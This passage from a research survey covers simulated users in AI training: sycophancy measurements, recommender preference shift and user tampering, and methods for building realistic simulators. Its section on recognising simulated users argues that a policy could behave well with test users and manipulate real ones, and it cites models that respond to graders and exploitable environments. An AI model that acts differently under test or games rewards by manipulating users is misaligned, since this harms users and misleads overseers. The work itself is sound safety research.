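In the PRISM-X experiment, for example, relationship-seeking raised the odds that people would rank a model first (odds ratio 1.12). For simulated users, the ratio works out at about 0.96, so the trait gave no advantage. A developer who relied on the simulated users would miss part of the incentive to encourage emotional attachment.

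Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found a similar difference in how users respond to agreement. The study took logged ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed the user's opinion, and compared the real user's next message with one written by a simulator. The main simulator was GPT-6 Luna, a later model from the same developer as ChatGPT. These are the shares of messages that disputed the assistant's reply or insisted on the user's own position:

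| Assistant's reply | Judged correct? | Real users | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges the user | Yes | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenges the user | No | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorses the user | Yes | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorses the user | No | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users reacted mostly to whether the assistant agreed with them, while Luna, the simulated user, reacted mostly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a user's mistake, Luna often corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. A policy trained with Luna would therefore get less approval for agreeing with a mistaken user than it would get from real users.

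That protection would fail when the self-played user makes the same mistake as the model. Self-play might therefore discourage flattery only about errors the model recognises. Huang's results don't test this, and they vary between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 responded to agreement much as people did, although they objected more often overall. The labels also came from a model related to Luna, so "correct" partly means correct in that model's judgment.

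Simulated users do not always distort measurements of sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) tested three assistants with three simulated users and found that each assistant's sycophancy rate varied by 4 to 7 percentage points across the users. When both the assistant and the simulated user were DeepSeek models, the assistant's rate stayed in its usual range of 38% to 42%. However, another failure that the benchmark measures became much more common with stronger simulators. The comparison also used fixed assistants, so it doesn't show how the choice of simulated user would affect training.

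### Whether a policy can recognise simulated users

A policy that can single out vulnerable users might also distinguish simulated users from real ones. It could then behave well in simulated tests and manipulate real users afterwards. There seems to be no direct evidence that a model has done this, so the argument for this risk relies on separate findings.

Simulated users are often recognisable as simulated. The retrieval study described earlier found that a classifier could distinguish prompted simulators' messages from those of real users. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) reports that customers played by GPT-4o-mini scored very low on realism with both human raters and a classifier, while a small model retrained to imitate customers did well. *SimulatorArena* has a judge model guess which of two conversations involved the real user, and a developer could give the same task to the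 policy.

Models can also recognise text from their own family. Choi and colleagues asked models which of five families had written a response, and each model was best at recognising its own. Many exceeded 90% accuracy on their own family, but this may be partly because they named it too often. On mathematics, the GPT models scored only 0.37 out of 1 on a measure that also penalises false alarms. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) had models question a partner that was either another copy of themselves or a different model imitating one. The models used style as a clue, along with questions about science and logic. In both studies, the models had instructions to identify the other model, and that model did not play a human user.

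Some models respond to signs that they are in training or under test. Højmark and colleagues describe transcripts in which a model chose what users wanted because it expected the grader to reward that choice. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit. Suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. These findings make it more plausible that a model could identify a simulated customer, though none of them shows that one has.

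A policy trained only with simulated users has no direct reason to distinguish them from real ones, because it never meets a real one. Its tactics may still depend on the simulated users' style, and so happen to disappear with real people. Training with both kinds of user creates a stronger incentive to distinguish them. If a developer rewards the policy for real customers' ratings and penalises manipulation in conversations with simulated users, the highest-scoring policy could manipulate the customers and behave well with the simulated users. This is an inference, but the colour experiment makes it credible, because there the policy needed only a user's favourite colour to decide whom to manipulate.

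## What recommender systems show about simulated users

A recommender is a program that chooses what to show a user next, such as a video, a news article or a page of products. Its choices can change what the user wants later, and so influence the behaviour it learns from. Researchers have studied this problem with simulated users, and one group tested a simulation-trained policy on real customers. None of the simulated users in this section is a copy of the policy it is used to train or test.

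### Why a recommender needs simulated users

A simple recommender picks whatever the user is most likely to click now. One trained with reinforcement learning instead aims for the most clicks or purchases over a long series of recommendations, so it has to learn how each recommendation affects the user's later choices. *RECSIM* (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulation with two kinds of content. "Chocolate" gets a lot of attention immediately, while "kale" gets less but tends to raise satisfaction over time. The paper also cites experiments on live systems in which the number and quality of adverts slowly changed how well adverts worked, and more varied YouTube recommendations slowly changed how much people engaged with the site.

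Like recorded conversations, logs of past behaviour show only how users responded to the old system's choices. A simulator's output is a guess at how they would have responded to different choices.

In RecSim, the developer writes down guesses about users. One part of the program creates users, each with a limited amount of time and a hidden interest in every topic, scored from −1 to 1. Another creates items with topics, lengths and hidden quality. The policy receives only some of these details and proposes a short list of items. A choice rule then picks one, and the policy receives the user's response, such as a click or the time spent. A transition rule updates the user's interests, satisfaction and remaining time. The developer can set the starting values by hand or, according to Google Research's *RecSim* announcement, learn them from an application's data.

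Ie and colleagues built RecSim to compare algorithms, and they say they don't expect anyone to deploy policies learned in it. Researchers can train a policy on simulated users who choose by one rule and test it on users who choose by another, which is a form of cross-simulator evaluation. In one RecSim example, users start out interested in low-quality topics, and the policy gets more reward by moving them towards better ones. The designers count that change as a success, but the same training would teach the policy to move users towards worse topics if that brought more reward.

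### A simulator built from customer records

Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Virtual-Taobao*, built a learned simulator for the search engine of Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site. They first showed some real customers randomly chosen rankings and collected about 400 million records of what happened. One network learned to generate customers and their search requests. A second learned to simulate a customer's response to a page of results, which was to buy, turn the page or leave.

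The customer network trained alongside a network that imitated the search engine, so that the simulated customers would work with more than one kind of engine. Both networks earned reward when a third network could not distinguish their interactions from real ones. The policy then practised on the simulated customers and earned a reward of 1 for each purchase.

A strong learning algorithm soon did well with the simulated customers and badly with real ones. The simulator was most accurate when the policy behaved like the engine behind the records, and most of that engine's actions, which were lists of numbers that set the ranking, had been small. The researchers therefore reduced the reward for unusually large actions:

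r′ = r / (1 + ρ · max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

Here r is the original reward and ‖a‖ is the size of the action. With the paper's settings of ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01, a purchase after an action of size 1.01 has its reward halved. In live use, the policy trained with this penalty always produced more sales than the one trained without it.

The main live test compared the penalised policy with two simpler methods that had learned directly from the same records. Customers bought something on 10.1% of result pages with the penalised policy, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% with the others, and revenue rose by more than 2%. Shi and colleagues give no margins of error and don't compare the policy with Taobao's usual ranking. Still, this is a real gain for a policy trained only on simulated customers.

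The simulator also went out of date. The researchers tested a trained policy in new simulators built from data collected a day, a week and a month later, and its advantage shrank each time. When they built the original simulator with plain imitation of customers' actions, the policy trained in it did worse than random ranking after a month.

*Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises Virtual Taobao for containing no actual products and because the policy's actions don't affect what the customer does in the next round. In the simulator, a customer's features and request stay the same from page to page, and a new customer arrives after each purchase or exit. The policy therefore can't raise its reward in training by changing customers' tastes. It might still change real customers' tastes, but this wouldn't show up in the simulator.

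### How changing tastes can earn more clicks

Preference shift is a change in what users want caused by the system serving them. Suppose a viewer wants a cooking video on 40% of evenings, a history video on 40% and a football video on 20%. The recommender has no information about which kind she wants on a given evening. It shows her one video, and she clicks only if it matches what she wants. Cooking videos don't change her tastes, but each football video raises the chance that she wants football the next evening by 10 percentage points, to a maximum of 80%.

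| Over ten evenings | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if her tastes had stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooking | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Always football | 5.9 | 2.0 |

Football gets fewer clicks than cooking at first, catches up after five evenings and then moves ahead, because her tastes have become easier to predict. A recommender that maximizes only tonight's clicks would show cooking, while one that maximizes clicks over all ten evenings would show football, even though its first few recommendations suit her worse. The reward counts clicks and doesn't include the loss of the wider range of videos she used to enjoy.

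### Short-sighted training is not always a safeguard

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested an obvious remedy, rewarding only the immediate click, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if acting on it would raise the system's score but the learning method doesn't lead the system to do so.

In their simplest test, which involves no users, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step, so an agent trained only on immediate reward should not cooperate. With ordinary training, it did not. The researchers then added population-based training, the method from the Overcooked experiments that replaces the worst agents with copies of the best. Many agents then learned to cooperate, because selection favoured those that had benefited from their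 own earlier cooperation. A short-sighted version of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, also kept cooperating in three of five runs without this selection.

They then simulated a news site. Showing an article to one type of user made that type more interested in its topic, and users returned more often when the top article interested them more. The recommender was trained only to predict clicks. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, but users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster too. The audience typically ended up as a single type of user. Moving each learner between copies of the environment, so that it didn't benefit from its own earlier actions, solved the problem in the simple tests but not on the news site.

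The same could happen with chat assistants. If a developer trains several versions on single replies and keeps the one that brings users back most often, that choice favours long-term effects on users that the training objective left out.

### A recommender that polarises users first

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, point out that Krueger and colleagues did not use the deep reinforcement learning found in recent recommenders. They define user tampering by a causal path in which a recommendation changes the user's opinions, the new opinions change later clicks, and the clicks produce reward. A system can learn to tamper if this path raises its reward. It has learned to if the same training would have produced different recommendations had recommendations not affected opinions.

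In one simulation, a policy recommends 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users range from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The strongly left-wing user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Articles from the opposing side make users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 75%. This rule simplifies findings that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

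Q-learning produced a policy with a three-stage strategy. With a left-wing user, the policy spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's preferences. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which got few clicks but strengthened the user's views, and spent the second half showing left-wing articles to the now more partisan user. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whose opinions it couldn't usefully change, it mostly recommended centrist articles. It also used the three-stage strategy on users it had not been trained on.

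A much simpler policy earned similar reward by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with the most-clicked source. Tampering was therefore hardly necessary, yet training repeatedly produced it. The experiment used a basic form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually, so a large recommender might not find the same strategy.

### Penalising the shift

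Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to prevent such strategies by changing the reward. They score the items a user chooses in three ways: by the user's current tastes, by the tastes the user started with, and by the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations. The new reward is a weighted sum:

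E[ r(current tastes) + ν₁ · r(initial tastes) + ν₂ · r(tastes under random recommendations) ]

In the football example, adding the score for initial tastes at equal weight gives cooking 8.0 and football 7.9, just enough to reverse the choice.

Their simulated users gradually adopt tastes that are easier to satisfy, following a model from economics. The researchers also made users with certain tastes choose more predictably, so that a recommender could gain by moving people towards those tastes. These are the total scores under each measure, with equal weights:

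| | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term with the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement but moved users to tastes far from the ones they started with. The new reward prevented most of this shift but reduced engagement by about 30%. The short-sighted recommender also shifted tastes, though less.

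A company can't observe its users' true tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a network to infer them from logged choices and predict how they would change under a new recommender. They then used the network as a simulator to train policies. For the long-term policy trained with the ordinary reward, the network predicted engagement of 6.49, close to the true 6.40. But it predicted 7.17 for the sum of the three scores, compared with a true 3.36, mainly because its estimate of what users would have liked under random recommendations was wrong. A simulator can therefore predict engagement well and still miss much of the change in users. The network still ranked the policies in the right order, and training in it with the new reward produced a policy with a true sum of 15.52.

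### What these simulations say about people

In all three studies, the users who shifted were simulated, and the researchers had written their behaviour. Krueger and colleagues say that their users change "by construction", and Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to shift users' preferences. The studies show that learning algorithms can find and use a way to change users if one exists. They can't show how easily real people's tastes change, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

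Tests on real people show that recommendations can influence them, but not that a recommender has learned to exploit that influence. Carroll and colleagues cite studies in which changing the content people saw affected their behaviour, mood, beliefs and preferences. The advertising and YouTube experiments found effects that built up over months. The Taobao test measured sales and didn't check whether customers' tastes had changed.

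A penalty based on users' initial tastes, one of the proposed remedies, also discourages a recommender from responding when those tastes change for good reasons. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise this objection to an earlier proposal to reward a recommender according to a fixed model of the user's tastes. Under that proposal, someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting too little of it. Comparing users' tastes with what they would have become under random recommendations avoids some of this problem, but random recommendations are a poor guide to how a person would develop if left alone. Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty will sometimes punish harmless changes.

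### Shoppers played by language models

Recent simulators use language models as shoppers. The one in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) presents each page of recommendations as text, with a title and short description for every item, and gives more detail when the simulated shopper clicks. A developer can set this up without any customer records, but then has no evidence that the simulated shoppers choose the way real ones do.

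*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated shoppers react realistically to bad service. The Google researchers collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with a chatbot. About a fifth of the conversations were with a deliberately poor agent that misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and used a degraded search. Participants then reviewed each turn and reported how they had felt. Average frustration was 0.16 with the poor agent and 0.06 with the good one, while average satisfaction was 0.23 with the poor agent and 0.38 with the good one.

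*ConvApparel* tested three simulators built from Gemini models. The first was a role-playing simulator whose prompt told it to quit if it became too annoyed. The second was shown three similar real conversations before each message, and the third was trained on real shoppers' messages. For the main test, the second and third used only conversations with the good agent, and were then paired with the poor agent for the first time. Both showed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people had. The role-playing simulator mostly stayed polite and patient, according to Meshi and Goldman (2026) in a shorter account of *ConvApparel*.

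None of the three simulators passed for human. A classifier trained to spot simulated conversations gave all of them an average score of 0.004, where 1 means certainly human. Even a simple classifier using only single words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. But a classifier trained only on the role-playing simulator's conversations mistook almost all of the learned simulator's conversations for human ones, so the learned simulator lacked the most obvious signs of being simulated.

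The judge model's satisfaction ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with shoppers' own reports. Human readers' ratings did no better, at 0.16, but the judge's and readers' ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with each other. If a judge model supplies the reward, training may therefore favour conversations that look satisfying to an observer over ones that satisfied the user.

Meshi and colleagues tested only one kind of poor agent and did not train a recommender with any of these simulators. They did not establish how realistic a simulator must be to train a good recommender.

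### Customers who decide not to buy

The ConvApparel shoppers were paid to shop and spent none of their own money. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Liang Chen used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents looking for a partner for an adult child. Of these customers, 793 went on to pay.

Chen stopped 374 of the conversations at up to three points each and had Claude, playing the customer, write the next message. Another prompted model rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). Simulated messages scored 0.09 higher than real ones for customers who eventually bought, and 0.40 higher for those who didn't. Among non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. At one point where the real customer wrote "Busy", the simulated customer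 asked "How much?" A DeepSeek model playing the customer produced nearly the same gap between buyers and non-buyers.

Chen then told the simulated customers that they could be uninterested or impatient. The difference from real messages fell to +0.10 for non-buyers and became −0.19 for buyers. The gap between the groups hardly changed, so Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

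That conclusion doesn't follow, because even a perfect simulator would show a gap. Suppose ten customers have had identical conversations so far. Five then say they are busy, and one of them eventually buys. The other five ask about the price, and three of them buy. A perfect simulator would produce the price question half the time, because the conversations so far don't distinguish buyers from non-buyers. It would therefore look too keen compared with the six non-buyers, two of whom asked about the price, and too reluctant compared with the four buyers, three of whom asked. The instructed customers showed the same pattern.

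The average over all customers is a fairer measure. With buyers weighted at their real proportion of 28%, the simulated customers were too keen by about 0.31 before the instruction and 0.02 after it. A prompt may therefore have fixed more of the problem than Chen suggests, though simulated customers can be right on average and still wrong at particular moments.

The reactions to sales tactics are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on sorting customers by what they did later. After a sales pitch, 75.2% of the uninstructed simulated customers' messages showed them considering a purchase, compared with 45.3% of real customers' messages. After a neutral question, the figures were 4.7% and 3.5%. A policy rewarded for signs of interest would learn from these simulated customers that pitching works much better than it does. However, Chen didn't train a policy, and language models labeled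 the messages without a human check.

### What carries over to conversation

Chat models can have the same basic incentive to influence users, as the manipulation experiments showed. Recommender research also shows that the influence can begin with a step that looks like a mistake, such as showing left-wing users right-wing articles. A developer who inspects only single replies would probably miss this influence.

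Taobao's data are harder for chat developers to match. Its developers had hundreds of millions of records, could show customers random pages to see how they reacted to unusual choices, and had to predict only three actions. Chat companies also have large logs, but a user can reply with any text, and random replies from an assistant would reveal little about how people respond to good ones. Chat developers have no simple equivalent of Taobao's penalty either. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model keeps the policy's wording familiar, but it doesn't keep conversations within the range where anyone has compared the simulated user with real people.

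Taobao's simulated customers also learned from customers' actions, but through a network separate from the policy, so their mistakes were not especially likely to match the policy's. When language models play the user, many of them make some of the same mistakes. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) had six language models answer survey questions as people from 12 countries and found that the models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. Answering surveys is different from shopping, but the result suggests that testing a policy with several language models can miss the errors they have in common. A policy that plays its own user shares all of that user's errors.

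A recommender can change its users only through what it shows them. In self-play with live weights, a training update can also change the simulated user's tastes directly, as in the earlier example of the customer who came to prefer the old town. The reward then rises as if the policy had persuaded people, although no real user's tastes have changed.

Conversation is easier in one respect, because a simulated customer's goal is written in its prompt, whereas Carroll and colleagues had to estimate what users originally wanted. If the policy talks the Lisbon guest out of wanting a quiet room, a program can still score the booking against the original request. But the program would also mark down an honest agent whose guest gave up the quiet room after learning what it cost.

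## Ways to build and check a better simulated user

Most of the failures described so far involve a simulated user who is easier to serve, more predictable or easier to fool than a real one. Developers can change the user's prompt, train the user on human data, or give the policy a wider variety of users:

| Remedy | Main risk it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mood or persona in the prompt | Users who are all polite and patient | Almost nothing |
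| Profile of a real user in the prompt | Predictable wording | Chat logs, and a model to analyse them |
| Training on users' messages | Assistant bias | Large amounts of data and computing |
| Reward for passing as human | Copying what one person said instead of learning how people write | A strong judge model |
| Practice at difficult behaviour | Easy users | Written scenarios and a judge model |
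| Several simulators | Exploitation of one simulator's habits | Running more models |
| Real opening messages | Unrealistic requests | Chat logs |

A developer can change the prompts and opening messages while still having the model play the user itself. Training the user on human data normally produces a separate model, so the developer gives up self-play to get a more realistic user.

### Personas and directive amplification

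The easiest remedy is to add a line to the prompt that makes the simulated customer angry, hurried or confused. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, tested such lines on τ-bench, where the customer's instructions often include a mood as well as a task. They used a language model to remove the instructions about mood and manner, then compared results with and without them. GPT-4.1 was the agent in every test, and six other models each played the customer.

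When the prompt described the customer as "extremely distraught", Llama 3-70b wrote stage directions into its messages, including sobs and choked-back tears. GPT-4o just wrote that it was really upset. Zhu and colleagues call the exaggeration directive amplification, and its size depends on the model:

| Simulated customer | Measure | With mood instructions | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70b | Role-play markers | 8.6% | 0.9% |
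| GPT-5-mini | Frustration words | 16.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | Average message length | 1,218 characters | 514 characters |
| GPT-4o | Frustration words | 1.2% | 0.9% |

The mood instructions made customers harder to serve on retail tasks. Removing them raised the agent's average success there from 61.4% to 68.4%, with gains of 1.8 to 16.7 points depending on which model played the customer. The average on airline tasks hardly changed. Real customers get upset too, and no people took part in this comparison, so it can't show how much of the extra difficulty was realistic. Zhu and colleagues regard it as artificial. Either way, a policy trained with the more theatrical customers would practice partly on messages that few people would send.

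### Profiles of real users

Zhu and colleagues replaced invented moods with descriptions of real people. GPT-4o read logged chats and wrote profiles of 7,275 users, each with up to 15 instructions about how the person writes. Every instruction came with examples from that person's messages, which show the simulator how strongly to express a habit. One profile includes an instruction to use "hmm" to show hesitation, with two lines in which the user did so.

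To test the profiles, the researchers took 600 logged conversations and removed any example that came from the conversation under test. GPT-4o then played the user and the assistant, so the same model was on both sides, and it also judged whether the simulated user matched the real one:

| Aspect of the user | Matches without a profile | Matches with a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and mood | 7.2% | 39.0% |
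| Writing style | 6.2% | 26.2% |
| Technical knowledge | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| How information comes out | 7.7% | 36.0% |
| Pace and order | 6.5% | 32.0% |
| Average | 24.2% | 45.3% |

Technical knowledge matched almost every time anyway, which inflates the average. Without that row, profiles raise the average match from 6.9% to 33.3%. They therefore help a model that plays its own user, but most of the mismatch remains. The model also judged its own output, and no person checked its verdicts in this comparison.

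Profiles can also introduce errors. On τ-bench, they lowered the agent's success by about 3 points on average, but the effect ranged from a gain of 7.3 points to a loss of 15.5, depending on the model and the type of task. In one airline task, the customer was supposed to cancel two particular reservations. A terse profile led the simulated customer to ask the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four. A real customer who wanted to keep the other two would probably have been more careful. If this happened in training, the policy would lose reward for the simulator's mistake.

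### Training on what users wrote

A prompt leaves the habits of an assistant model in its weights. To change those habits, developers fine-tune the model on logged conversations, with the user's messages as the text to predict:

L(φ) = −Σ log u(xₜ₊₁ | Hₜ, yₜ; φ)

Here u is the simulator, φ its weights, Hₜ the conversation so far, yₜ the assistant's reply and xₜ₊₁ the user's real next message. The assistant's words stay in the context but don't count towards the loss, the reverse of how developers normally train an assistant. Suh and colleagues built their learned simulator this way, and people preferred the assistant trained with it, which is the strongest human evidence for any remedy here.

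Fine-tuning rewards the simulator only for the message that one person happened to send. Someone whose booking fails might realistically complain, rephrase the request or give up, but a simulator that predicts a complaint gets no credit if the person in the log rephrased. Rewarding similarity to the real message has the same problem.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, instead reward a simulator for being hard to tell from a person. A judge model sees the user's earlier messages and two possible next messages in random order, one real and one simulated. It gives a score s from 1, if the real message is clearly the human one, to 7, if the simulated message seems to be. The reward is:

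r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 1 earns 0, a score of 4 earns 0.5, and scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. The reward is capped because a simulated message shouldn't look much more human than a real one. If the judge strongly prefers the simulated one, the simulator has probably found something that the judge overvalues, which happened in the researchers' early experiments. With the cap, GRPO doesn't reinforce an attempt that scores 7 more than one that scores 5.

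The simulator was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which the researchers first fine-tuned on real messages. The judge was a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters. In a test with 360 people, participants saw a user's history and two messages, and picked the one they thought the real user had written. They chose the simulated message this often:

| Simulator's training | Chat with an assistant | Reddit discussions |
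|---|---|---|
| Real messages only | 49% | 41% |
| Then rewarded for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Then rewarded for passing as human | 57% | 50% |

On chat, the reward for passing as human did significantly better than either alternative. On Reddit, it beat fine-tuning alone but not the reward for similar content. The 57% is slightly suspicious because a perfect imitation would score 50% and the margin of error is about 5 points. The simulator may have learned to match people's expectations of how users sound, which the cap was meant to discourage. People were generally worse at spotting the real message than Claude Sonnet 4.6, the separate judge.

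Wang and colleagues warn that a simulator could learn to exploit the judge's blind spots. Their judge and simulator come from the same model family, so they may share some blind spots. The method also needs several past conversations from each user, and the human test covered only one message at a time. The researchers didn't train an assistant with the simulator, so the test can't show whether a more human-sounding user produces a better policy.

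### MIMESIS: teaching a simulator to be difficult

Phan and colleagues trained a simulator and then a policy. Their simulator, MIMESIS, comes in versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters, both built from Qwen3.5 models in three stages.

In the first stage, the model learned to predict people's next messages from 21.2 million examples. This took nearly five days on 32 graphics processors. In the second, it learned from 2,155 conversations in which people had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's replies. The model learned to write a thought, hidden from the policy, before each message.

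The second stage repaired some damage from ordinary fine-tuning. Logs contain messages without the thinking behind them, so a model that learns only from logs learns to skip the thinking. On one role-play test, the original 9-billion-parameter model wrote a median of 540 words before answering and scored 60.7. After fine-tuning on people's messages, it wrote 56 words and scored 25.7. When the training data also included people's reported thoughts, the model wrote 583 words and scored 63.0 after the final stage of training.

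The third stage was reinforcement learning on 24 tasks at once. Of these, 23 came from the OdysSim project and covered skills such as conversation, role play and predicting people's judgements. The other task taught difficult behaviour. To define it, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5.6 label awkward behaviour in the 2,155 conversations and merge the labels into 13 kinds. The examples here apply them to the Lisbon booking:

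| Behaviour | What the guest might do |
|---|---|
| Hidden criteria | Reject a room for lacking a balcony, without having mentioned one |
| Shifting goalposts | Ask for parking once the agent has found a room |
| Not answering questions | Ignore a question about the budget |
| Persisting with the impossible | Keep asking for a hotel that is full |
| Leaving something out, then blaming the agent | Omit the dates, then complain that they are wrong |
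| Switching task | Start asking about flights before choosing a hotel |
| Piling up restrictions | Rule out the district with all the suitable hotels |
| False premise | Insist on a discount that nobody offered |
| Vague impatience | Write "still wrong, hurry up" |
| Abandoning the conversation | Stop replying before the booking is complete |
| Self-contradiction | Ask for one night after asking for two |
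| Overloading | Ask for a hotel, a restaurant and a tour in one message |
| Belittling | Call the agent useless |

Hidden criteria were the most common (285 cases), followed by shifting goalposts (94) and unanswered questions (78). These counts come from one sample of chatbot users and may not apply to hotel guests.

MIMESIS practised these behaviours as a customer talking to a frozen support agent for up to eight turns. A third of the scenarios called for no difficult behaviour, so that the simulator would also learn to be an ordinary customer. A judge model scored each conversation on four points:

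r = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

The score e measures whether the behaviour appeared, p whether it came at a suitable moment, n whether the conversation was natural, and c whether the customer kept to the facts of the scenario. The reward was halved if the simulator described the behaviour instead of showing it, for instance when the customer announced that it would now act frustrated. This fault appeared in 41% of the larger model's conversations at the start of training and had largely disappeared after 50 steps.

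This formula gives little weight to keeping to the facts. A customer who gets every fact wrong still scores 0.9 out of 1 if they are difficult at the right moment and in a natural way. That could reward the kind of mistake that led the airline agent to cancel four reservations. However, the larger model's score for keeping to the facts rose slightly during training, so this weakness seems to have done little harm.

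### How realistic MIMESIS is

MIMESIS resembles real customers more closely in how hard it is to serve than in how it writes. On τ-bench, its calibration error was 0.069, against 0.188 for GPT-5.5, though the doubt about the comparison's human baseline applies here too. Its communication style scored 51.8 out of 100, slightly below GPT-5.5's 55.2. When Phan and colleagues left out the training on difficult behaviour, MIMESIS's overall index on τ-bench fell from 80.2 to 73.9.

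In the same comparison, when the original 9-billion-parameter Qwen model played the customer with only a prompt, the GPT-5.5 agent's success rate was 14.9 points lower than with real people. A small model that plays its own user may therefore be harder to serve than a person, perhaps because it explains the task badly. Hiding parts of users' replies also makes them harder to serve, but the developer controls what is hidden.

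### Training a policy with MIMESIS

Phan and colleagues froze MIMESIS before training the policy, an 8-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen3 series. The two models are related but have different weights. A developer who wants the simulated user to keep learning needs another safeguard, such as seeded iterated learning, to keep the two models from developing shared conventions.

They trained one policy with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with MIMESIS, using the same algorithm for 100 steps in five environments. They then tested both policies in those environments and three new ones, with nine simulated users that neither policy had trained with:

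| User in the test | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | Trained with MIMESIS and coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 26.9 | 31.1 | 32.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.5 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.3 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 24.5 | 28.2 | 29.9 |
| Ditto-8B | 27.6 | 29.8 | 32.1 |
| Osim-8B | 25.7 | 29.3 | 29.7 |
| HumanLM-8B | 27.0 | 30.7 | 32.5 |
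| Sotopia-7B | 24.7 | 29.0 | 31.4 |
| Mean | 26.1 | 29.5 | 31.1 |

The policy trained with MIMESIS did better than the one trained with GPT-5.5 for every simulated user in the test, including GPT-5.6, a close relative of GPT-5.5. The last four users are models that other researchers trained to simulate users, and one of them, Osim-8B, learned from some of the same material as MIMESIS. That overlap doesn't explain the advantage, which averages 3.4 points both for those four and for the five general-purpose models.

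The choice of simulated user for training still mattered less than whether the policy was trained with one at all. With Ditto-8B as the test user, the untrained policy scored 19.5. Training with GPT-5.5 added 8.1 points, and training with MIMESIS instead added another 2.2. All nine test users were also simulated. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, people showed no preference despite a 12-point gain with a new simulator, so real customers may not notice a gain of 3.4 points.

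The coaching in the last column is the method described earlier, in which a coach turns the simulator's private thoughts and next message into a note on each of the policy's replies. A copy of the policy reads the note and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of the original reply:

weight = σ(5 · [log π(token | history, note) − log π(token | history)])

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the note raises a token's probability from 10% to 15%, the token's weight is 0.88. If the note lowers it from 10% to 5%, the weight is 0.03, and if the note doesn't change it, the weight is 0.5. Training then makes each token more likely in proportion to its weight, alongside the usual GRPO update. This gives the policy more detailed feedback than one score per conversation, but it requires an extra model call for each reply.

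### Mixing simulators

Training with several simulators makes it harder for a policy to exploit the habits of any one of them. Together, the simulators can also resemble real users more closely than each does alone. Suppose half of real users write tersely and half write in detail. A simulator that is always terse and another that always gives details would each be a poor match alone, but they would match this mix if each played the user in half the conversations. If both always gave details, combining them would not improve the match.

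Mehri and colleagues tested this by picking one of two models at random to play the user in each conversation. They measured the distance from real users with the Jensen–Shannon divergence described earlier, where lower is better and two groups of real users differ by 0.028. These are their results on coding:

| Pair | First alone | Second alone | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.246 | 0.248 | 0.226 |
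| gpt-oss-120b and UserLM-8b | 0.343 | 0.349 | 0.309 |
| gemma-4-31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.297 | 0.427 | 0.346 |

The first two mixtures were closer to real users than either member alone, though still far from the human baseline. The third was worse than gemma-4-31B alone. Mehri and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between gemma-4-31B and Claude Haiku 4.5, but Haiku alone was also much further from real users than gemma-4-31B was. On this measure, a mixture can't be further from real users than the average of its members, but it can easily be further than the best one.

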